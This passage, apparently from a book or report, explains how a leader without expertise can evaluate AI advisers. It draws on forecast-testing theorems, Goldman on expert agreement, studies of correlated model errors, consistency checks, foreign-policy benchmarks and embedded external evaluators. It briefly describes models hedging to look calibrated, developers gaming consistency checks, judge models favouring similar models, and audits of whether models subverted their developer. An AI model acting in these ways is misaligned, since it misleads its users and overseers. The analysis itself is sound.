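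The most useful condition to give up is probably the requirement that the test pass every true expert. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart 2009), the tester compares the adviser's forecasts with her own. The adviser passes if its forecasts gave a higher probability to what happened than hers did and also differed enough from hers. Without the requirement to differ, an ignorant adviser could disagree with her until it got ahead by luck, then copy her forecasts from then on. An ignorant adviser is certain to fail this test if the tester's beliefs about how events might unfold are sound. A true expert fails only when the tester would quickly have learned the right probabilities anyway, so she loses little by rejecting it.

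Another approach is to ask the adviser when it will know enough to make a sharp prediction. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) describes a test that requires an expert to name a date by which it will be able to make such a prediction about future frequencies. The test works only for theories that someone could learn from data. The leader could ask the adviser that recommends waiting to name a date by which it will be able to predict how often inspectors detect split training runs.

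### Comparing two advisers

Suppose a rival state's parliament votes every week on some arms-control measure. Each week, at random and with equal probability, the measure has either a 90 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of passing. One adviser always says 50 per cent. The results will give no reason to doubt this forecast, because they look exactly like a series of fair coin tosses. Another adviser knows which chance applies each week and says 90 or 10 per cent accordingly.

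If the likelier result happens in nine of ten weeks, the informed adviser's forecasts imply a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, for the actual results. The other adviser's forecasts imply 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Statisticians call these probabilities likelihoods, and the informed adviser's is about forty times the other's.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) used this comparison to reverse the impossibility result. A tester with only one adviser can't distinguish a fair coin from a random choice between two biased ones. With a second adviser who can see which biased coin was picked, she can tell the two cases apart. The ignorant adviser can still hedge against whatever happens, but as Stewart explains, it can't predict what the informed adviser will say. If it saw the informed adviser's forecasts first, it could copy them, so the leader should collect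 both sets before showing either to anyone.

Under the theorem, when one adviser knows the true probabilities, either the comparison identifies that adviser or the two advisers' forecasts are close. In the second case, the leader loses little by following the wrong adviser.

Comparing two advisers can't show that either is any good. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) imagine a fair coin deciding whether it rains, with one forecaster always saying 60 per cent and another always saying 10, so both are wrong. Their test ranks a forecaster between 0 and 1 by dividing the probability it gave to the observed weather by the sum of the probabilities both forecasters gave. After ten days, five of them rainy, the forecaster who says 60 per cent has a rank of about 0.99. A leader who read that as 99 per cent confidence in its forecasts would be badly mistaken. Kavaler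 and Smorodinsky also prove that no test can always rank the correct forecaster higher, whatever its rivals do.

Their result on speed is more encouraging. If the tester ignores the questions on which the forecasters nearly agree, she can very probably identify the informed one within a number of questions set in advance. The leader's staff should therefore look for questions on which the two advisers disagree. If both expect a rival parliament to reject a measure, its vote will provide almost no evidence about which adviser to believe.

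*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a different test, called cross-calibration. The tester checks each adviser's calibration separately for each forecast that the other made. In the voting example, she would take all the weeks when one adviser forecast 50 per cent and the other forecast 90. The measure passed in about nine-tenths of those weeks, so the adviser that forecast 50 per cent fails. A true expert always passes, whatever the other advisers do.

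### Comparing recommendations

These comparisons work because everyone sees whether the predicted event happened. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a harder case, in which a government makes repeated decisions and an opposition recommends alternatives. The public sees the results of the government's choices but never learns what the opposition's alternatives would have led to. One side knows everything the other knows and more, and each cares only about looking better informed.

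If both sides commit at the same time, a suitable scoring rule can identify the better-informed one in the long run. If one side can respond to the other's choice, no such rule works in general. In one special case, the government accepts or rejects a series of risky projects, and rejection has a known result. The public can then identify the better-informed side if the adviser speaks first, but not if the government does. A leader who wants a fair comparison between her judgement and an AI adviser's should therefore record its recommendation before she announces her decision.

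The scoring also changes how the government behaves. A leader who cared only about outscoring her AI adviser might sign a worse treaty to do it. Babichenko proves that when there are two options, no scoring rule that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and choosing at random would also achieve half.

### When being fooled does no harm

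A test that passes an ignorant adviser is a problem only if following the adviser leads to worse decisions. Echenique and Shmaya's *You won't harm me if you fool me* describes a test for a decision-maker who starts with her own theory. The test is guaranteed to pass a true theory, and it passes a false one only when adopting it would not do her substantial harm compared with keeping her own.

Suppose the leader's staff make their own forecasts and drop the adviser if their forecasts ever have 20 times the likelihood of the adviser's. The chance of ever dropping a true expert is at most one in 20, however long they continue. But the ratio of likelihoods grows quickly if an adviser is consistently worse. It passes 20 after about 62 questions if the staff's forecasts give the actual results 1.05 times as much probability per question on average. An adviser that survives for years can't have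 been much worse than the staff on average, so following it in many small decisions will have done little harm.

This protection suits decisions that come up often, such as how much fuel to keep in reserve. It helps much less with a one-time decision, such as whether to sign a treaty, because the adviser may fail the test only after the leader has signed. It also protects her only from doing worse than she would have done by following her own theory, which may have been poor. Echenique and Shmaya add that if many people with different theories apply such tests, they may collectively reject most theories, true or false. A cabinet that let every minister veto an adviser on this basis might therefore reject every adviser.

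### What applies to AI advisers

The theorems assume an adviser with unlimited computing power, and some strategies for passing elaborate tests may be too hard to compute in practice. Lance Fortnow and Vohra found that limiting the ignorant adviser's computation can make effective tests possible. But such an adviser could still pass a calibration test, because Foster's method needs only a table of past results and a random number, which a developer could add to a chatbot in an afternoon.

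Most of the theorems also assume one long sequence of events, in which the adviser learns each result before making its next forecast. Foster's method relies on those results, so it can't be used if the leader's staff collect all 300 forecasts before any results are known. An adviser could still look calibrated, though, by knowing how often such events usually happen.

The theorems describe the worst case, in which the adviser is determined to pass the test. A language model's forecasts may simply be its best guesses. But a developer that rewarded a system for calibration alone could train it to hedge in much the same way as that adviser, even if nobody intended to deceive the leader. True experts are well calibrated too, so she can't tell from the company's calibration chart whether its AI adviser is expert or ignorant.

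She learns more by giving both advisers the same questions and comparing their likelihoods. She should also compare them with her staff's own forecasts and with an imaginary adviser that always gives the usual frequency of such events. If neither AI system beats the imaginary adviser, she has little reason to trust either one's forecasts about the treaty. If both beat it easily but their forecasts are nearly identical, the comparison gives her no reason to prefer one, though she may be tempted to take their agreement as a sign that both are right.

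## Agreement with other advisers and with itself

Suppose the leader puts the treaty question to five more AI systems, and four of them recommend waiting. Counting the original two, she now has five votes for waiting and two for signing. Counting votes takes no knowledge of arms control, so agreement looks like an indirect credential that any novice can use.

Goldman warns that the number of people who agree may mean little. He imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, and a rumour that someone hears from several people who all got it from the same source. Hearing the rumour from more of these people doesn't make it any more likely to be true.

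### What a second opinion adds

Goldman supports this with Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Let H be a claim, for example that a trial will detect a split training run within a year, and let X be an adviser that believes it. The weight of X's belief as evidence is the ratio

P(X believes H, given that H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, given that H is false).

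The leader should multiply her odds on H by this ratio. An adviser right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions has a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. Even odds then become 2.3 to 1, a probability of 70 per cent. A ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged.

If a second adviser, Y, also believes H, she multiplies again, this time by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

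If Y blindly follows X, Y believes H whenever X does, whether or not H is true. Both probabilities are therefore 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing to X's. This holds even if Y shares all of X's beliefs and so is exactly as reliable as X.

Y also adds no evidence if it agrees with X 80 per cent of the time regardless of whether X is right, because the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, and in that case Y is at least partly conditionally independent of X. Two advisers are fully conditionally independent if, once the truth is fixed, knowing one's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Simple independence is the wrong requirement, because two good advisers will often agree just because both are often right.

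According to Goldman, an adviser can gain this independence in two ways. It can reach its belief without relying on the other adviser, like a second eyewitness or a laboratory that runs its own experiment. Or it can listen to the other's reasons, think of objections the other never considered, and find that the reasons still hold.

### Two advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time

The gain depends on how often the advisers are wrong together. The table shows this for a yes-or-no question with even odds beforehand and two advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time.

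| Second adviser | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that their shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70% |
| Conditionally independent of the first | 49% | 9% | 84% |
| Wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong | 58% | 18% | 76% |
| A copy of the first | 70% | 30% | 70% |

The third row follows from counting the answers to 100 questions. Each adviser gets 30 wrong, and both are wrong on 18. The second adviser's other 12 mistakes fall among the 70 questions the first got right, so both are right on 58. They give the same answer on 76 questions (58 + 18), and that answer is right on 58 of them, or about 76 per cent.

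Advisers with overlapping errors also agree more often, on 76 questions out of 100 rather than 58. So when a leader's advisers agree regularly, that may be a reason to give their agreement less weight.

A minority of advisers can therefore be more likely to be right. Suppose the five systems that recommend waiting all run on the same underlying model, the two that recommend signing are independent, and each system is right 70 per cent of the time. The five count as one adviser, so their advice gives odds of 2.3 to 1 for waiting. The advice of the other two gives combined odds of 5.4 to 1 for signing, so the evidence overall favours signing by about 70 to 30. Goldman similarly argues that creationists wouldn't become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

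### Followers who choose their guru

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady (2007) agrees that judging a claim by how many experts support it is often a bad idea, but he offers a qualified defence of the practice. He argues that Goldman's principle, that a non-independent opinion adds nothing, isn't true in general. He thinks Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he finds Goldman's examples unconvincing.

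The principle does seem to fail when the novice is unsure how good the guru is. Suppose the leader thinks X is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time or a guesser who is right half the time, so she is 70 per cent confident in X's claim about a treaty. A neighbouring government has no view of its own and has adopted X's, but it tried several advisers before choosing X. She thinks there was an 80 per cent chance that it would choose X if X was an expert and a 40 per cent chance if X was a guesser. Its choice should raise her estimate that X is an expert from one half to two thirds, and her confidence in X's claim from 70 to about 77 per cent.

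Goldman's formula gives the same answer, because a government that chooses advisers carefully is more likely to be following X when X is right. The formula still holds, but it doesn't imply that someone who takes every opinion from another person has nothing to add.

The number of governments that use an AI adviser could be evidence of this kind if they tested it before adopting it. It is much weaker evidence if they bought it because it was cheap or because other governments had. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people choose one after another and can see the earlier choices. Once the first few people have chosen the same thing, the next person may reasonably copy them even if her own evidence favors a different choice, and from then on each new follower gives an observer no further evidence.

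### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could treat experts as independent unless she had a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, since the same third parties often influence everyone who works in a field. A default assumption is less necessary for AI systems, because researchers can give many systems the same questions and count the errors they share.

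Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. (The table above also has a 60 per cent, but that is how often the second adviser errs at all when the first one does.) On another set of questions, with 349 models, the rate of agreement on wrong answers was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

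*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. The simplest form of the measure takes how often two models agree, subtracts how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, and divides the result by the largest value it could have. Independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. The advisers in the third row of the table agree 76 per cent of the time, against an expected 58, so they would score 0.18 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.43. Among 130 models, the more capable ones had higher scores, even though Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models from other developers.

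They also found that AI judges are more generous to models similar to themselves. One judge rated 71 per cent of answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67 per cent of answers from a rival model. Yet the rival did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, getting 51 per cent right against 41 per cent. If a leader asks a third AI system to choose between her two advisers, its choice may partly reflect which one it resembles more.

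Those models are old, but newer ones share errors too. For *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers calculate the equivalent number of independent judges as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By that formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The researchers also ran five weaker models with two different prompts each. The average error correlation among these ten judges was 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

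If two advisers are each right 92 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, their agreement raises the chance that they are right to about 95 per cent. Agreement would raise it to more than 99 per cent if their errors were independent.

Independent judgments are less useful when the judges are often wrong. Hossain and colleagues got the most independent evidence by mixing strong and weak models, whose errors hardly overlapped. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the majority vote of the three strong models.

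Majority votes can also do worse than one good adviser. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5 per cent correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3 per cent. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a novice wouldn't know which one to believe.

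Even unanimous agreement among models is less reassuring than it looks. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, and on 6 of 200 harder ones, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer. That is about 3 per cent, far more than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. The gap remained when the pool contained only one model from each company.

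Forecasts are closer to what the leader needs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and he concluded that the three models work like a single oracle with some noise. That figure probably overstates the problem, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. An adviser that always said 40 per cent and another that always said 50 would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had copied the other.

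Different forecasts don't prove that advisers are independent either. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), which covers 15 models and 254 prediction-market questions, distinguishes weakly correlated errors from a mere spread of estimates. If three advisers give probabilities of 60, 75 and 90 per cent to an event that never happens, their forecasts are well spread out but all too high.

The leader could add people to her panel, as long as they haven't all asked the same chatbot. Spiro looked for signs that chatbots had influenced human forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Human forecasts had moved towards the models', but the general movement towards the truth was enough to explain this. The study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size he estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more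 accurate than the models, so they had less reason to copy them than a minister with ten minutes to prepare for a meeting would have.

### The same advice for every company

None of these tests involved strategic advice, but Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina described one that did in the *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, they gave seven leading models seven common business dilemmas, such as whether to sell distinctive products or compete on price, whether to use AI to help workers or to replace them, and whether to favour the long term or the short term. They varied the company, for example from a start-up to a conglomerate, and the wording of the question. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the total as 15,000 simulations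 and scenarios.

On most of the dilemmas, the models favoured the same option whatever the company was like. They preferred making distinctive products, helping workers and focusing on the long term. They differed noticeably only on whether a company should look for new opportunities or make more of what it already had. When the researchers let the models avoid the choice, the models often recommended doing both. Romasanta and colleagues called these preferences "trendslop" and attributed them to the fashionable associations that words such as "augmentation" carry in the models' training data.

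If a model would recommend distinctive products whether or not they suited the company, Goldman's ratio is 1 and the recommendation is no evidence that they suit it. Agreement among seven such models is still no evidence, because their ratios multiply to 1.

The study doesn't show that the advice was wrong, because the researchers had no results to compare it with. Perhaps most companies should think further ahead. But some companies do well by charging low prices, and an adviser that hardly ever recommends this will usually be wrong about them.

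Other researchers have found models more sensitive to context. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* reports a small pilot with 240 runs on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models responded strongly to details about the company, which could completely reverse GPT-4o's recommendation. The paper's subtitle nevertheless says that models converge on buzzwords "regardless of context". According to the University of Duisburg-Essen, detailed descriptions reduced the bias only modestly in the original study. The pilot is much smaller and used fewer models, so it doesn't outweigh the original, but it is a reason not to assume that every model ignores the facts it receives.

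### Whether it takes an expert to judge independence

Levy agrees that opinions add weight only if they are suitably independent, but he doubts that a novice can tell when they are. Scientists have to depend on one another. Co-authors often can't repeat each other's work, and a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. The right amount of reliance differs from field to field, so Levy thinks it takes a specialist to tell healthy reliance from herding. People who reject climate science take advantage of this difficulty by dismissing the consensus as groupthink.

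Part of this difficulty disappears with AI systems. The 349 models that Kim and colleagues studied had all taken an exam of 12,000 questions, which nobody could make every glaciologist do. An analyst who knows nothing about glaciers or treaties can count the errors the models share, without judging whether they relied on the same sources for good reasons.

Knowing how AI systems were built might help a leader less than expected in judging whether their opinions are independent. Kim and colleagues often couldn't get details of how companies had designed their commercial models, and company names are an uncertain guide. In their data, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting them. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated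 between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models made rough estimates of quantities, those from the same family had no more in common than other pairs. Kim and colleagues did find that sharing a company had some effect, so buying from two suppliers may help a little, but it doesn't guarantee two independent opinions.

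Outsiders may eventually not need the companies' documents. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that estimates of how differently two models produce their answers can predict how often they will fail together.

Levy's objection still has some force. The counts come from questions with known answers, and two systems could share few errors about Colombian law but many about rival governments. Some kinds of dependence also take an expert to judge. Suppose all five systems that recommend waiting cite the same inspection trial. The leader's staff can discover this by following the references, and they should then count the five opinions as closer to one. But if the trial was a good one, every competent adviser ought to rely on it, and only an engineer can judge whether it was.

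### Checking an adviser against itself

The leader can also check whether one adviser's answers are consistent with each other. People often know how correct answers must fit together even when they don't know the answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), by Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr, uses this knowledge to look for AI errors in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A strong chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sporting records would get better and then worse again, which is impossible because a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a crime to his record.

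A former tax lawyer could run similar checks on the treaty forecasts:

- The chance that a rival state will sign and the chance that it won't must add up to 100 per cent.
- A trial can't be more likely to detect a split run within one year than within two.
- Two rivals can't be more likely to sign together than either one is to sign.
- If an adviser gives a rival a 60 per cent chance of signing if she signs, and 30 per cent if she waits, its overall estimate has to lie between 30 and 60.

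The last check is especially useful because it covers both of the leader's options, while a track record can cover only one. She can also run all four checks today on predictions about events ten years away.

Paleka and other colleagues later turned the idea into a score in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, based on how much money a trader could make from an adviser's contradictions. If an adviser gives a 60 per cent chance both to "the rival will sign" and to "the rival won't sign", a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents. Each bet pays a dollar if it wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out one dollar, making 20 cents whatever the rival does. The researchers automatically generated sets of logically related questions, put them to AI forecasters and measured the contradictions. Forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to get better Brier scores once the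 outcomes were known.

### Repeating the question

The simplest test of an adviser's consistency is to ask the same question again. If an adviser recommends signing in five conversations out of ten and waiting in the other five, a leader who asked only once got something close to a coin toss. She can also check whether the advice changes when she alters details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the two options, the language of the question or a hint about which answer she would prefer.

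Consistency in a model's answers is much less informative than inconsistency. In *Shared Item-Level Error*, the random scatter in a model's repeated estimates was independent from one attempt to the next, so averaging could remove it. But the model's typical error on a question remained however often the researchers asked, and other models tended to err in the same direction. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found much the same when several copies of a model worked side by side and had to infer what their teammates believed. Opus 5.5 was wrong about 11 per cent of the time, and three copies were all wrong together 9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.15 per cent if their errors had been independent. The three copies were equivalent to 1.11 independent observers.

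The models in the *Harvard Business Review* study would have passed this test easily, since rewording the question seldom changed their recommendations. But their advice also mostly stayed the same when the company changed, so the leader should also alter something that ought to matter. She doesn't need expertise to choose what to alter, because the adviser has already told her what its advice depends on. If one adviser recommends waiting because inspectors can't detect a split training run, she can open a new conversation, say that a reliable method of detection now exists, and ask again. If it still recommends waiting, with equal confidence and new reasons, its original reason probably had little to do with its recommendation.

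### The surprisingly popular answer

Another method is meant to find the right answer when most advisers are wrong. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy described it in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Each person gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than the group predicted.

A standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes, so "no" gets more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about a fifth fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

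The leader could ask each of her seven systems what share of AI systems would recommend waiting. Suppose the five that favour waiting predict 90 per cent and the two that favour signing predict 80. The average prediction is about 87 per cent, but only 71 per cent of the systems recommended waiting. Signing is the "surprisingly popular" answer because more systems recommended it than predicted, even though most favoured waiting.

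This depends on the minority knowing something the others don't, and knowing that few others know it. It isn't clear that AI systems can predict one another's answers well enough for this. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tried a variant with three models, choosing the mark that their averaged predictions favoured. That variant doesn't compare the predictions with the actual answers, which is how the original method gets its information. Seven systems are also a very small crowd. If all seven had learned the same fashionable mistake, the method couldn't help, because a unanimous answer can never be less popular than the group predicted.

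### Why a failed check says more than a passed one

A leader who knows nothing about a subject can still find an error in an adviser's forecasts if they contradict each other. If an adviser gives 60 per cent to an event and 60 per cent to its opposite, at least one of those figures must be wrong by ten points or more, whatever the true probability.

Passing a consistency check rules out much less. An adviser that is certain no other country will ever sign the treaty can answer every question about it consistently, and could still be wrong every time. Her two advisers could both pass every check and give opposite recommendations, because one consistently assumes that rivals will follow early signatories and the other that they will cheat.

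Paleka and colleagues found a link between consistency and accuracy, so passing a consistency test is still some evidence of accuracy. It will probably be weaker evidence once developers start aiming to pass. A company could have its software answer every question and its opposite, then adjust both probabilities equally until they add up to 100 percent, which would turn 60 and 60 into 50 and 50. This would remove the contradiction without adding any information about the treaty.

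These checks also can't show that two advisers are independent. To test that, someone would need to ask both systems a few hundred arms-control questions with known answers and count how often they get the same ones wrong. The leader's staff can't write such a test, so they would have to find an arms-control specialist to write it, and the leader would need some reason to trust that specialist.

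## Outside assessors and the adviser's interests

Goldman's third source of evidence is the opinions of meta-experts, people who judge expertise. A specialist who writes an arms-control test for two AI systems is a meta-expert, because she is judging which of them knows the field. A leader can ask meta-experts to rate her advisers. She can also look at the advisers' formal credentials, since a degree or professional licence shows that an institution once judged its holder competent.

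Goldman explains that a field's authorities certify trainees who have mastered what those authorities consider its basic methods and facts. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the field behind it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental-health professionals had plenty of credentials but that their expertise was very much in doubt.

AI systems can earn credentials of a sort by passing law or medical exams. But a person who passes a bar exam has usually also learned a lot that it doesn't test, such as when to tell a client to settle. It is riskier to assume this of an AI system, because its abilities can be very uneven. There is also no exam for decisions such as whether to sign a treaty.

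### When it helps to ask who assesses the assessors

Levy objects that meta-experts leave the novice with the same problem, because the novice now has to know which meta-experts to trust. When people disagree about the experts, he expects them to disagree about the meta-experts too. Impressive credentials don't settle whom to trust. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with the industry-backed campaigns against mainstream science that Levy discusses. Opponents of COVID-19 vaccines cite Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology.

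The fourth step of the recognition regress assumes that choosing an assessor takes as much wisdom as choosing an adviser. Sometimes it takes less. There may be dozens of AI advisers, in versions that change every few months, but only a handful of organisations that assess them. One careful evaluation of an assessor then covers every adviser it rates, and several governments can share the cost. However, governments that rely on the same assessor will all repeat its mistakes.

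It also helps if the leader can check the assessor's work. Suppose the leader's staff take a published report on an inspection trial, alter three figures in one copy so that they no longer fit the rest, and ask each candidate to review both copies. The staff don't have to understand inspection to know which figures are wrong, because they altered them. A candidate that misses all three isn't worth hiring. One that finds them has shown only that it catches errors of this kind, which is still useful to know.

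Some assessors have more to lose than others from being wrong. An accountant who signs false accounts can lose her licence, and investors can sue her. If an assessor of AI advice faces no penalty for being wrong, its approval is weaker evidence that the advice is good.

Goldman suggests another way to stop the regress. Once a novice has used track records to verify a few experts, she can ask them about other people's expertise. Someone who forecasts well isn't necessarily a good judge of forecasters, but the leader has more reason to listen to that person than to a stranger.

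### Benchmarks of foreign-policy advice

The assessments closest to the leader's question are benchmarks, standard sets of questions that researchers put to many models. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* has 400 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI created it to measure the models' biases and preferences. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 tended to choose escalation, while Claude and GPT leaned away from it. All eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China. A conference version, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), still covers models from about 2024.

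The same two organisations published a successor in August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It tests eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the country that the model advises, and asks every question five times with the options in random order. In 25 scenarios, a state has to decide whether to cooperate with an agreement that limits nuclear weapons or their spread, which is very close to the leader's problem.

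The researchers didn't mark any answer as correct, however, so they can tell the leader how often a model recommends cooperation but not whether it should have. Their clearest results are about how much the models vary. In crises, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent for one Chinese model, ERNIE, to 23 per cent for another, GLM. All five answers to a crisis question matched only 43 per cent of the time. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues add that none of this is evidence that any model is suited to nuclear decisions.

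Scale AI may have an interest in the results, because Meta, whose Llama 4 is one of the eight models, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025. But the researchers have released the scenarios, the prompts and all 380,560 responses, so anyone can check them for favouritism.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) instead tests models in simulated crises from human training exercises and measures how often they choose the same action as the human participants. A high score is a good sign only if those people chose well.

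The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on resolving conflicts, does grade the advice itself. In *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026), it gave six AI systems three scenarios from its own work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria and scored their answers on ten dimensions. The average was 37.1 out of 100, up from 26.7 a year earlier, and no system reached the pass mark of 50. ChatGPT did best with 47.0, followed by Claude with 42.0 and Grok with 41.5. Mistral came last with 30.2, and only Gemini did worse than in 2025.

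A leader could reasonably use these scores to choose between ChatGPT and Mistral, but the half-point gap between Claude and Grok on three scenarios is not meaningful. The scores measure how well the advice meets IFIT's standards, and nobody knows whether it would have ended a conflict. The announcement gives no score for human advisers, so the leader can't tell whether her own foreign ministry would pass.

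Published evaluations of AI for foreign policy are rare. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 research records up to April 2026 and found only 12 such papers. Five dealt with real foreign-policy questions, and the other seven used strategy games such as Diplomacy. Pozniak and Sania read only titles and abstracts, and they accept that governments may run secret evaluations.

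Pozniak and Sania argue that foreign policy is hard to score because no one sees the results of rejected options. Governments also hide what they want and pursue several goals at once, so defining success is partly political. Pozniak and Sania therefore propose testing AI systems on smaller tasks, such as citing evidence accurately, listing options that don't escalate a dispute, and flagging treaty clauses that a lawyer should review. They would also compare the results with what officials already achieve without AI.

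An assessor could certify this sort of work on the leader's forty pages within the three weeks she has. But a system could pass every test and still recommend the wrong option, because in the tests a human combines the separate pieces of work.

CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* proposes that the American government add foreign-policy benchmarks to its regular assessments of how other countries adopt AI. The assessor would then have official standing, but also a national interest.

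### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Much better-funded assessment happens inside the AI companies, but it has a different purpose. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who can examine a company's models and safety practices with roughly the access of an employee. Six companies, including these two, then signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it was still unclear who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to.

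Anthropic has gone furthest. In October it gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among these categories.

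METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. So when a company says outsiders have reviewed its model, a leader should ask whether the company could have stopped them from publishing. She can understand the answer without technical knowledge.

Anthropic also says that evaluators should be financially independent of the company they examine. Yet it named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for Accenture's evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

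OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

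OpenAI had also dismissed three employees the month before. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

None of these evaluators is judging whether a model gives good strategic advice. Apollo will test four claims about OpenAI's models, including that training didn't reward them for subverting their developer and that they haven't tried to do so during internal use. A favourable report would give the leader some reason to think that her adviser has no hidden aims, but no information about how well it understands arms control.

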